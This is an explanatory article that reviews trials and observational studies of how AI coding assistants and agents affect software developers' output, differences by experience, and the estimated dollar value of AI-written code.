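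The largest trials took place inside companies during normal work. Between September 2022 and December 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before giving it to the rest. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers. Those who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 46%.

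Cui and colleagues also counted commits at Microsoft and Accenture, the measure used in the *Science* study. Copilot users made 13.55% more commits, but the standard error was 10 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6% to 33%. The trials therefore can't rule out the 3.6% gain found in the *Science* study, or no gain.

Daniotti and colleagues also compare their result with two natural experiments on Copilot, both of which found larger effects. Hoffmann and colleagues compared developers just above the threshold to qualify for Copilot access with similar developers just below it. Those with access shifted their work towards coding and away from project management, which can raise the number of commits even if nobody codes faster. Song, Agarwal and Wen studied Copilot's effect on open-source projects that people develop together.

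### Experienced developers who took longer with AI

Researchers at METR got a very different result in a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards for new work.

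The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take. The researchers randomly decided whether AI could be used on each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%. But participants in the web server experiment underestimated the benefit, putting the gain at 35% on average when the measured gain was 55.8%.

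Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons why AI had slowed people down, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. Many of the likely causes were specific to this kind of work, so the result is weak evidence of how AI affects a programmer starting a new project or working on unfamiliar code.

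### METR's second trial

METR (2026) started a new trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others withheld the tasks they most wanted to use AI for. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand, and AI cuts five of them to 1.8 hours each and the other five to 0.4 hours each. The trial will show a 45% reduction in time if she submits all ten, but only 10% if she withholds the five that AI speeds up most.

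A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made people less willing to take part. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Others found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running.

METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw results indicate. In its February progress report, METR (2026) says that recent models appear to cause "material acceleration". That conclusion relies on interviews and the likely direction of the bias, since both confidence intervals include zero.

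In a separate analysis, METR (2026) tried a method that didn't require anyone to work without AI. It used a language model to estimate, from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven METR staff, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each task. Compared with the time staff actually spent, the estimated savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold.

Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that such ratios overstate the productivity gain because some of the work would not have been worth doing by hand. If an engineer would otherwise have skipped a chart that takes five hours to build by hand, an agent that builds it in ten minutes has not saved her four hours and fifty minutes of work.

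Surveys have a similar problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, and its own staff reported the smallest increase of any group. METR thinks this may be because its staff remembered the gap between participants' beliefs about AI's effect and the measured effect in its first trial.

### From autocomplete to autonomous agents

Demirer and colleagues studied developers who had chosen to use AI, so they didn't have to persuade anyone to work without it. Their data cover more than 100,000 GitHub developers and three generations of tools:

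- Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types.
- Interactive agents edit files and run the program while the developer follows along.
- Autonomous agents work on a task unattended and then submit a pull request.

The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. A comparison group from the same year could have included people who used AI without leaving public traces, which would have hidden part of the effect.

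The table shows the average change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. By then, the burst of activity that often follows a new tool had faded.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Interactive agents | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Autonomous agents | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | Not measured |
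| Sum | 1,628% | 179% | 148% | 53% | 30% |

The headline figures are rounded sums of these rows. The gain in commits is 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents added, and 180% with all three. But nobody followed one group of developers through all three stages. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025.

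The 30% increase in releases is less certain than the 180% increase in commits. It doesn't include any effect from autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves, and it covers only developers who had published a release in the 11 weeks before adoption. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code users, but the estimates for Codex and Copilot's interactive agent were close to zero.

People may adopt a tool just as they become busier, so Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Commits settled 14% higher after developers bought GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, which the researchers interpret as no lasting effect. Commits settled 23% higher after developers started using Docker, a tool for packaging software. Docker itself may have made developers more productive, so the researchers treat 23% as an upper limit on the bias from this timing.

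A bias of 23 percentage points would reduce the gain from interactive agents from 109% to 86%, which is still large. But it would reduce the gain from autocomplete from 36% to 13%, almost the same as the commit estimate in the company trials. The claim that agents raise commits substantially is therefore much more reliable than the exact figure for autocomplete.

The timing suggests that better models, more than practice, increased the gains from agents. Among people who adopted Claude Code soon after its release, the effect first fell and levelled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Early Copilot users, whose model didn't change during the period studied, showed no such rise.

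### Why more code led to few extra releases

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model of software production. Lines of code go into files, files into commits, commits into pull requests, and so on up to a release. Each stage needs the previous stage's output and further work, such as checking or planning. If AI speeds up only the first stage, people become the bottleneck at the later ones.

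Let *G* be output at one stage with AI divided by output without it. If AI doesn't help directly at the next stage, the corresponding ratio there is:

*G*ₙₑₓₜ = [*θ* × *G*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* is how much a stage's output depends on the stage before it. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is how easily extra code can make up for a lack of human work, from not at all at 0 to easily above 1. The researchers chose a *θ* of 0.75 and a *σ* of 0.25 because these best fitted the autocomplete results. With this *σ*, *ρ* is −3.

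Autocomplete users wrote 228% more lines of code, so *G* starts at 3.28. For files, the formula gives [0.75 × 3.28⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3), or about 1.54. Using each result as the next *G* gives the other predictions.

| Stage | Predicted gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 54% | 51% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% |
| Projects worked on | 13% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% |

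With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10%, only slightly more than autocomplete did. Agents did better than the formula predicts at several stages, which fits the idea that they also help with later work. For example, an autonomous agent can prepare a whole pull request.

The close fit isn't strong evidence for the bottleneck account, because the researchers chose two values to match just five results, and they call the model highly stylised. Some projects also publish releases on a fixed schedule, so each release could contain more improvements without releases becoming more frequent. In the company trials, pull requests rose more than commits, the opposite of the pattern here, although the margins of error were large enough that the difference could be due to chance.

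App store data offer a separate check on whether more code means more useful software. Apple's store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before 2025 and around 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are worse or whether users don't have time to find and try them.

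### Access to a tool and intensity of use

Daniotti and colleagues point out that most earlier studies measure the effect of having access to AI, not of using it a certain amount. People who have access but never use the tool lower the average effect, so this difference can't explain why those studies found larger gains.

Cui and colleagues also corrected for people who didn't use the tool, using the random offer of access to estimate the effect on those who took it up. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders later raised this to 42.5%. For example, if the offer raised use by 42 percentage points and average output by 11%, and had no effect on people who ignored it, the gain for those who took it up would be 11% / 0.42, or about 26%.

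This correction still treats everyone who tried Copilot as a user, whether they accepted one suggestion and soon stopped or relied on it all day. The AI share in the *Science* study distinguishes light from heavy use, at least when AI writes whole functions.

The 3.6% is the gain at an AI share of 29%, so a fair comparison requires scaling the other results to that share. Daniotti and colleagues averaged the lab and field experiments and estimated that they imply a gain of 6.0% to 15.7% at that share. Multiplying the main results by 0.29 gives a similar range, with 6% for the Google trial, 8% for the company trials and 16% for the web server experiment.

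That simple calculation assumes that the people who used AI in the trials had it write all their code. If it wrote only half, an AI share of 29% would be more than half of theirs, and the implied gains would double to between 12% and 32%. The gap between the trials and the 3.6% could therefore be larger than the study's comparison suggests.

The AI share also misses short completions and chatbot advice. If single-line completions raise a developer's output after she subscribes to Copilot, Demirer and colleagues would count the whole increase, but almost none of it would appear as an effect of AI in the *Science* study's regression.

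### Adopters and everyone else

Demirer and colleagues estimate the gain for people who chose to adopt a tool, many of whom presumably expected it to suit their work. The company trials estimate the gain for people who used Copilot because they were offered it. The regression in the *Science* study also draws on occasional users whose AI share changed between quarters. If keen adopters benefit more than occasional users, these studies should find different effects even for the same tool.

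The measured effect also depends on the mix of busy and occasional contributors. In Demirer and colleagues' data, the least active quarter of developers made 85% more commits after adopting autocomplete, while the other three quarters made 21% to 26% more. Going from one commit a week to two is a 100% gain, so a sample with many occasional contributors can have a high average percentage gain even if the extra output is small.

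Daniotti and colleagues suggest that such differences between samples may explain part of the gap, because they found gains only among experienced developers. Nobody has tested this directly, for example by reweighting the GitHub data to match the mix of developers in a trial.

### Time per task and commits

A percentage reduction in task time is smaller than the percentage increase in output it makes possible. If each task takes half as long, a person can do twice as many per hour, so a 50% reduction in time equals a 100% increase in output. The table converts the main task-time results in this way.

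| Study | Change in time per task | Equivalent change in tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 tools | −55.8% | +126% |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 tools | −21% | +27% |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025 tools | +19% | −16% |
| METR, late 2025 tools, returning developers | −18% | +22% |
| METR, late 2025 tools, new developers | −4% | +4% |

Developers can't turn all the time they save into more code. Cui and colleagues note that coding is only part of the job, which is one reason they expected smaller gains at work than in a lab. Suppose a developer spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week coding, and AI cuts the time per coding task by 21%. She saves 3.4 hours. If she divides those hours between coding and other work in the same proportion as before, she spends about 1.3 of them on coding and completes about 11% more tasks, well below the 27% in the table.

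The number of commits can also change without any change in the work done. Becker and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the tasks before deciding who could use AI, so longer code or smaller commits couldn't create a false gain. But their method can't detect the benefit when AI lets someone take on a task they would never have listed.

### Older tools and newer ones

Better tools can't explain why the *Science* study found a smaller effect than the early trials. Its data run to the end of 2024, while the web server experiment used the 2022 version of Copilot and the company trials ended in 2023, so better tools should have made the effect in the *Science* study larger.

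Newer AI tools help explain the much larger gains in recent data. Using the same measure and similar matching for both, Demirer and colleagues found that interactive agents raised commits about three times as much as autocomplete did. AI initially slowed down METR's returning developers but probably sped them up within a year, although selection problems make the size of that change uncertain.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic mentioned earlier that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. His estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

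### Thresholds and measurement error

Daniotti and colleagues tested two explanations for their smaller estimate. The first was that AI helps only once a developer uses it heavily. This would produce large gains in trials that push people to use AI throughout a task, but little gain in a study of mostly light users. They found little evidence of such a threshold.

The researchers consider measurement error a more promising explanation, and their estimates rose substantially when they corrected for it. The 3.6% estimate would have to be 1.7 to 4.4 times as large to match the 6.0% to 15.7% implied by the experiments. In the earlier illustration, noise in the AI share halved the estimate, so correcting for it would give about 7%. An error of that size could explain the gap with the Google trial, but not the gap with the web server experiment.

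## Who uses AI most, and who gains from it?

In 2024, AI wrote 37% of the functions by US developers who had just joined GitHub and 27% of the functions by those with the longest history on the site. However, Daniotti and colleagues found that commits rose with AI use only among experienced developers. By contrast, two studies of company staff found larger gains for juniors.

### AI use by experience

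The researchers measured experience by GitHub tenure, the number of years since a developer's first recorded activity on the site. This can differ from years of programming. For example, someone who wrote private code for a bank for 20 years and opened a GitHub account in 2024 counts as a newcomer.

In the preprint, AI use declined gradually with tenure on GitHub. Developers' AI share was about two percentage points lower than newcomers' after three years, five points lower after five and eight points lower after eight. In the top group, developers with at least 13 years, it was ten points lower, with a margin of error of just under three points. But tenure explained less than 1% of the variation in AI share, so it is a poor predictor of any one person's AI use.

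These figures appear to be averages over developers, so someone who posted three functions counts as much as someone who posted 300. They can't be combined to get the national 29%, which is a share of functions.

Some of the gap could come from errors in the detector. Beginners often follow tutorials, and tutorial code tends to have full comments and descriptive names, much like a chatbot's. If the detector wrongly flags beginners' code more often, they will appear to use more AI than they do. The preprint includes a check on code from 2019, when the true AI share was zero at every level of experience. The estimates for the groups range from about −4% to 8%, so false alarms could account for part of the ten-point gap.

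Company data also show heavier use among newer staff, at least for autocomplete. In the Microsoft part of the Copilot trials, Cui and colleagues found that 81.6% of developers with below-median time at the company eventually tried the tool, compared with 72.1% of the rest.

The pattern was different for coding agents that developers run by typing commands. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. Junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying GitHub's agent, Copilot CLI, than mid-level engineers, while senior engineers, one level above mid-level, had about 22% higher odds. If 10% of mid-level engineers tried it in a given week, just under 9% of similar juniors and 12% of similar seniors would do so.

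The type of tool may explain the reversal, since using an agent means defining a task and checking more code than autocomplete produces. But by 2026 the engineers had also been able to use other versions of Copilot for years, so juniors may have been satisfied with what they already used.

### Women and men

Daniotti and colleagues found no difference in AI use between women and men, although most earlier research had found one. In the preprint, they inferred gender with a program that looks up first names in a dictionary and takes the country into account. The program can't detect how someone identifies, and it leaves ambiguous names unclassified. People who use a nickname or a company name on GitHub may also be missing from the comparison.

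In the preprint, men's AI share is 1.5 percentage points below women's, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.6 points below women's share to 1.6 points above it. A large male lead is therefore unlikely in this sample, although the published estimate may differ somewhat.

Wrong guesses about gender would make any real gap between men and women look smaller. Suppose a sample has 900 men and 100 women, and the program labels 3% of the men as women and 5% of the women as men. The group labelled as women would then contain 95 women and 27 men. If men's true AI share were ten points higher than women's, the measured gap would still be just under eight points, so errors of this size couldn't hide a large gap.

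Surveys do find a gender gap in AI use. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reported that women in Denmark were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. The survey covered 11 occupations, including teaching, journalism and software development. Women who publish Python code on GitHub may be more interested in new programming tools than women in those occupations generally.

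The two studies also measured different things. If 60 of 100 men use AI for half their code, and 44 of 100 women use it for 68% of theirs, AI writes about 30% of the code in both groups. A survey that measured only whether people use AI would still find a gap of 16 percentage points.

### The gain among experienced developers

For senior developers, an AI share of 29% was associated with 6.2% more commits per quarter than no AI use. This estimate comes from the same kind of regression as the overall 3.6%. At 27%, the AI share of the most experienced group, the gain would be about 5.8%.

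The researchers found no statistically significant change in the number of commits by early-career developers. They also found that almost all the growth in new combinations of libraries came from senior developers.

The paper's main text doesn't give the cutoff, in years, between the two groups, and it shows the confidence intervals only as error bars in a chart. The cutoff matters because a group with less than two years on GitHub could be mostly students, while one with less than eight would include many established professionals. The dataset *Data from* records experience as a continuous variable, so other researchers can try different cutoffs.

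The overall estimate gives a rough idea of the effect for early-career developers. If the 3.6% were an equally weighted average of the two groups, a 6.2% gain for seniors would imply a 1.0% gain for early-career developers. If seniors had 70% of the weight, the early-career figure would be −2.5%. The regression weights the groups less simply, but a small gain and a small loss are both possible.

### Is the difference between the groups real?

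An estimate is usually called statistically significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A result that isn't significant can mean that AI has almost no effect, or that the data are too noisy to detect an effect. For example, if the estimate for early-career developers were 1%, with an interval from −3% to 5%, it would be consistent with no gain, but also with the 3.6% average for all developers.

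The researchers need to test the difference between the two groups directly, because a significant result for one group but not the other isn't enough to show that they differ. The table gives two invented cases with the same estimates, 6.2% for seniors and 1.0% for early-career developers, but different standard errors.

| Standard error in each group | Interval for seniors | Interval for early-career developers | Interval for the difference |
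|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 points | 5.0% to 7.4% | −0.2% to 2.2% | 3.5 to 6.9 points |
| 2.0 points | 2.3% to 10.1% | −2.9% to 4.9% | −0.3 to 10.7 points |

In both cases, the senior gain is significant and the early-career gain is not. Only in the first is the difference between them significant.

The first case is probably closer to the study. In the preprint, the standard error for commits across all developers works out to about 0.4 points at an AI share of 29%. If the developers were split into two equal groups, each group would have a standard error of about 0.6 points. The published data differ from the preprint's, and early-career developers may be harder to measure, but a gap of about five points would probably still be significant.

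A single regression could test this by adding one term to the earlier equation:

ln(*N*ᵢₜ + 1) = *β* × *y*ᵢₜ + *δ* × (*y*ᵢₜ × *s*ᵢ) + *η*ᵢ + *τ*ₜ + *ε*ᵢₜ

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 for senior developers and 0 for the others. *β* is the effect for early-career developers, and *δ* is how much larger it is for seniors. The confidence interval for *δ* would show whether the effect differs between the two groups. Ideally, the model would include separate quarter effects for each group in case their output follows different trends.

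Even a significant difference between senior and early-career developers could come partly from measurement. Early-career developers may write fewer functions, which would make their measured AI shares noisier and shrink their estimated gain. For example, if the true gain were 8.9% in both groups, and noise reduced it to 70% of that for seniors and 50% for early-career developers, the estimates would be 6.2% and 4.4%. Noise would have to remove almost 90% of the effect to bring the early-career estimate down to 1.0%, so it is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

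Newcomers also have short records. Someone who joined GitHub in 2023 has no quarterly data from before ChatGPT, so there are fewer quarters to compare in the regression. If newcomers tend to post a lot of code when they join and then lose interest, their commits will fall while AI use is rising across the site, which would make AI look less useful to them than it is.

### Why experience might help

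Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers understand AI-generated code and spot its mistakes more quickly. Suppose a chatbot takes one minute to write a function that would take any developer 30 minutes by hand. A senior who finds and fixes a mistake in it in ten minutes saves 19 minutes. A beginner who needs 35 minutes to do the same would have finished sooner without AI.

Some engineers at Microsoft gave similar reasons in a survey that Murphy-Hill and colleagues analysed. One thought the tools suited senior developers, who can break work into small pieces and review the results, and doubted that juniors "who 'don't know what they don't know'" could use them as effectively. These comments are opinions and do not measure juniors' work.

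Daniotti and colleagues support their explanation by citing a natural experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, in which developers shifted from project management to coding. That study followed 187,489 developers week by week from July 2022, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *GenAI and the nature of work* (2025). The shift to coding could raise seniors' commits more than juniors' because seniors usually have more coordination work to give up.

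But this is a different mechanism from catching mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly studied accomplished developers, because GitHub had offered Copilot free to people who maintained popular projects, and didn't compare them with beginners. Among these developers, the shift towards coding was larger for those with lower measured ability. This doesn't contradict the results for GitHub newcomers, but it is weak support for the idea that more skilled developers gain more.

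Ye's 2025 study of open-source projects at US public companies, *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI*, is closer to what Daniotti and colleagues found. Ye used the launch of Copilot to estimate AI's effect and found that it raised senior developers' coding productivity, while juniors created more valuable projects instead. Ye argues that juniors need to impress employers, and that routine code is a weaker sign of ability when AI can write it. If so, counting commits could miss part of what juniors gain.

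In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking*, Sarkar (2026) found that more experienced workers accepted code from the agent in the code editor Cursor more often and were more likely to ask it for a plan first. This fits the idea that senior workers give better instructions, although accepting more code may not mean getting more done. A beginner may cautiously reject code that an expert would accept after a quick look, or carelessly accept almost everything.

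### Evidence that juniors gain more

Contrary to the *Science* study, Cui and colleagues found suggestive evidence in the Copilot trials that recent hires and employees in junior roles accounted for most of the gains. The companies assigned Copilot at random, so busy periods can't explain the result.

The breakdown by seniority is imprecise, however, because the researchers knew the seniority of only the 1,746 developers at Microsoft. The estimated increase in pull requests there was 27%, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Splitting the developers into two equal groups would raise the standard error to about 18 points in each, so the groups' gains would have to differ by about 50 points to be clearly distinguishable. The researchers also made more precise estimates by comparing developers before and after they adopted Copilot, but those estimates don't rely only on the random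 assignment.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found larger gains for juniors when they compared each engineer's weeks with and without agents. Mid-level engineers merged 21% more pull requests in weeks with three days of use than in weeks with none. The increase was larger for junior engineers and for senior managers. It was particularly large for engineers in their first year at the company, but some of them were probably still learning the job and would have become more productive anyway.

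This method can't show that the tools caused the increase, because engineers may use them most in weeks when they have many small tasks to finish. Juniors were also less likely to try an agent, so those who did may have been unusually keen. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that juniors can't benefit from AI.

Demirer and colleagues sorted developers by how many commits they made before adopting AI, not by experience. The table shows their results for interactive agents. The last column is the product of the two before it and gives a rough number of extra commits.

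| Developers by earlier activity | Commits per week before | Increase | Extra commits per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | 0.4 | 217% | 0.9 |
| Second quarter | 1.5 | 113% | 1.7 |
| Third quarter | 4.2 | 79% | 3.3 |
| Most active quarter | 20.7 | 62% | 12.8 |

The least active developers had by far the largest percentage gain in commits, but the most active developers added about 14 times as many commits. The gap between the two groups therefore narrowed in relative terms but widened in absolute terms. Percentage gains differed even more between groups for autonomous agents, ranging from 105% in the least active quarter of developers to 7% in the most active.

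These results don't directly contradict the *Science* study, because low activity isn't the same as inexperience. A software architect with 20 years of experience may make one commit a week, while a student makes 30. The study by Demirer and colleagues shows that occasional contributors gain a lot in percentage terms, but it doesn't show whether beginners do.

### What beginners learn when AI helps

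Programmers who use AI to produce more now could learn more slowly. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Anthropic researchers Shen and Tamkin tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers. They all knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. They completed short coding tasks with Trio, and the researchers gave an AI assistant to a randomly chosen half. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the parts of Trio they had just used.

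The AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Participants who had the assistant write everything tended to score poorly, while some who asked it conceptual questions or asked for explanations did well. The researchers didn't assign these approaches at random, however, so greater motivation may partly explain the better scores.

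If senior developers benefit from AI because they can find mistakes, beginners who rely on it too much may be slower to learn the skill they need to use it well. The experiment can't show whether this happens over a career, because it tested people right after a short task. Someone who learns less from each task but completes many more of them might still catch up. The experiment also provides little evidence about developers who use AI for work they already understand.

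### How the results could fit together

The studies define experience differently, so the same person can count as senior in one and junior in another. A 24-year-old who joined GitHub at 14 and Microsoft last year is experienced by GitHub tenure, but in the company trials would count as a recent hire and probably as a junior.

Junior developers at companies have also been selected through job interviews, and they have colleagues who review their code, assign suitable tasks and explain mistakes. A newcomer to GitHub may be a student working alone. If AI makes more mistakes than a beginner can find, it may help only beginners whose code someone else reviews. Both sets of results could then be right, with AI helping juniors at Microsoft but not beginners who have nobody to check their work.

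The type of tool may matter too. Autocomplete can remind a new employee how to use a library that a veteran already knows. Writing a whole function with a chatbot requires the user to describe the problem well and judge the answer. The company trials tested autocomplete, while the *Science* study mostly measures this kind of chatbot use. But the agents at Microsoft required even more judgement, and juniors still appeared to gain more from them, so the type of tool can't be the whole explanation.

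Researchers could test some of these ideas with the deposited GitHub records. They could sort developers by both tenure and earlier activity to check whether beginners gain less than veterans who were equally active. They could also look separately at projects with one contributor and projects with many, since the data include the number of contributors. In a better test, researchers would give AI to randomly chosen beginners, some with an experienced reviewer and some without, and measure both their finished work and what they learned.

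Daniotti's remark in the Complexity Science Hub's press release that "Beginners hardly benefit at all" is too broad for now, because it rests on early-career developers' commits to public Python projects up to the end of 2024. Wachs told Corvinus University of Budapest that the gap between junior and senior developers was "widening, not closing". That is a reasonable reading of the output estimates, but the study didn't measure skill or pay. The published abstract says more cautiously that AI "may widen skill gaps".

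### Hiring of junior developers

Daniotti and colleagues write that the unequal gains make careers and learning paths highly uncertain for early-career developers. If AI makes seniors more productive but not juniors, employers might hire fewer juniors, and fewer people would then get the experience they need to become senior. The study has no data on hiring, so this is a possible consequence, not a finding.

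Using payroll data, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that US employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. Employment of older developers didn't fall in the same way. Across occupations, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI also did worse than those in less exposed jobs, even after the researchers accounted for changes that affected a whole company.

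AI probably wasn't the only cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. By the study's estimate, AI was then writing only about 5% of new Python functions in the United States, so it is unlikely to explain the start of the decline. It could have contributed more later, as its share rose.

The fall in employment also doesn't show which view of juniors' gains is right. Employers might be hiring fewer juniors because AI doesn't make them more productive, or because it makes each one so productive that fewer are needed. GitHub activity doesn't show which explanation is right either, because a graduate struggling to find a job may post more public code to attract an employer.

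## How much is the extra code worth?

Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI was adding $23 billion to $38 billion worth of code a year in the United States at the end of 2024. They multiplied the country's spending on programming work by 3.6%, the increase in commits associated with an AI share of 29%. They also had to estimate the spending, because official statistics don't report it.

### What employers spend on programming

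Adding up software developers' salaries would give the wrong total. Developers spend part of their time in meetings, and people in many other jobs, such as statisticians, write some code. The researchers therefore estimated how much working time goes to programming in each of about 900 occupations. The preprint describes four steps:

1. They took a list of about 20 tasks for each occupation from O*NET, a US database of jobs. Its surveys show how often workers do each task. For example, about 35% of online merchants process customers' payments daily.
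2. They converted these frequencies into shares of working time.
3. They asked Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta, how much of each task consists of programming.
4. They multiplied each occupation's programming share by its number of workers and their average pay, then added up the results.

This example uses an invented occupation with 50,000 analysts who each earn $100,000 and have only three tasks. The weights and programming ratings below come from the preprint, but the frequencies are made up.

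| Task | How often | Weight | Share of time | Rated as programming | Time spent programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code to analyse data | Half the workers daily, half several times a day | 360 | 55.6% | 90% | 50.0% |
| Reconcile bank records | Daily | 240 | 37.0% | 10% | 3.7% |
| Set goals for the department | More than weekly | 48 | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

The analysts spend 53.7% of their time programming. Their pay totals $5 billion, so the occupation adds about $2.7 billion to the national figure.

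The weights are roughly the number of times a year someone does a task, with 240 for a daily task and 480 for one done several times a day. A two-minute job therefore counts as much as a four-hour one if people do both equally often. Daniotti and colleagues also tried a second method, which gives each frequency category a fixed share of the working day. The two methods' totals differed by less than 2%, but neither uses data on how long a task takes.

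The wording of the question to Llama mattered much more. With official wage statistics, a simple five-point scale gave a total of about $640 billion, while a more detailed scale gave $440 billion. Most of the difference came from tasks that have little to do with programming. For example, Llama's rating for locating underground pipes and wires before starting work counted as 12.5% programming on the simple scale and still 5.5% on the detailed one. Such errors add up in large occupations. If 5 million workers earning $50,000 each were wrongly recorded as spending 5% of their time on programming, the total would be $12.5 billion too high.

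Using census data instead of the official wage statistics raised the total by 12% to 20%, mainly because the census includes self-employed people. The preprint's estimates ranged from $440 billion to $746 billion across all the combinations.

The published range is $637 billion to $1,063 billion. According to *Data from*, the researchers replaced the 2023 wages with wages from May 2024 and used a newer version of O*NET. They probably also added benefits such as health insurance, because the paper refers to "labor costs" and cites official figures on what employees cost their employers. If benefits make up 30% of that cost, adding them to the preprint's wages gives $629 billion to $1,066 billion, almost the same as the published range. The Complexity Science Hub still describes the new figures as wages.

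The number of software developers offers a rough check on the published range. *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs* (Bessen, 2026) puts the number at 2.5 million in February 2026. If each costs an employer $200,000 a year, their programming costs at most $500 billion a year, and less if they spend time on other work. Other occupations would then have to account for at least $137 billion to reach the bottom of the range and at least $563 billion to reach the top. The lower figure is easy to believe, since engineers, scientists and analysts write a lot of code. The upper one depends more on small amounts of programming in jobs that may involve none.

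### The dollar estimates

Multiplying the published range by 3.6% gives $23 billion to $38 billion. The 3.6% is already the gain at a 29% AI share, so multiplying by 29% as well would count that share twice.

The researchers also calculated a lower and a higher estimate. If AI raises output only in Python, which they put at 17% of GitHub code, the value falls to about $4 billion to $6 billion. If the gains implied by experiments are right, it rises to between $38 billion and $167 billion. The table compares these figures with those in the preprint.

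| Version | Assumption | Gain in output | Value per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | The study's own estimate | 3.6% | $23–38 billion |
| Published | Only Python gains | 3.6% of Python code | $4–6 billion |
| Published | Gains implied by experiments | 6.0–15.7% | $38–167 billion |
| Preprint | The study's own estimate | 2.4% | $9.6–14.4 billion |
| Preprint | Commits and pull requests in other studies | 8.2% | $33–49 billion |
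| Preprint | Task times in trials | About 16% | $64–96 billion |

The preprint's main estimate was 2.4% of a rounded wage bill of $400 billion to $600 billion. The published estimate is about two and a half times as high, because the gain in commits is 1.5 times as large and the wage bill is 1.6 to 1.8 times as large.

The preprint's highest estimate averages gains of 16.5%, 6.3% and 26% from three sets of trials, but the researchers scaled only the first two to an AI share of 30%. Scaling the 26% in the same way would reduce it to 7.8%, and the estimate to between $41 billion and $61 billion.

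The range of $23 billion to $38 billion reflects uncertainty about the wage bill but not about the 3.6% gain. If the margin of error on that gain is 0.8 percentage points, as in the preprint, the range widens to $18 billion to $47 billion. Both ranges assume AI caused the whole gain. If half of it came from developers using AI more in busy quarters, the value would be half as large.

The Complexity Science Hub's summary that AI adds "at least $23 billion" a year is too strong, because the paper's own Python-only scenario is well below that.

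### Is an extra commit worth as much as an average one?

The calculation assumes that 3.6% more commits means 3.6% more value. But the extra commits might be worth less than average if they are small fixes to code that a chatbot got wrong, or features that nobody would have paid a person to write. If they are worth half as much, AI adds $11 billion to $19 billion.

But the calculation also treats all developers' output as equally valuable, which could make the result too low. The study found gains only among senior developers, who usually earn more. Suppose seniors earn 70% of all programming pay and produce 6.2% more, while everyone else gains nothing. The overall gain, weighted by pay, would be 4.3%, worth $28 billion to $46 billion.

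### Code inside companies

The researchers apply results from public Python projects to all programming work in the United States, most of which produces private code. If AI wrote only 15% of that code, and each percentage point of AI share brought the same benefit, output would rise by 1.9%, worth $12 billion to $20 billion. The benefit per percentage point could also differ.

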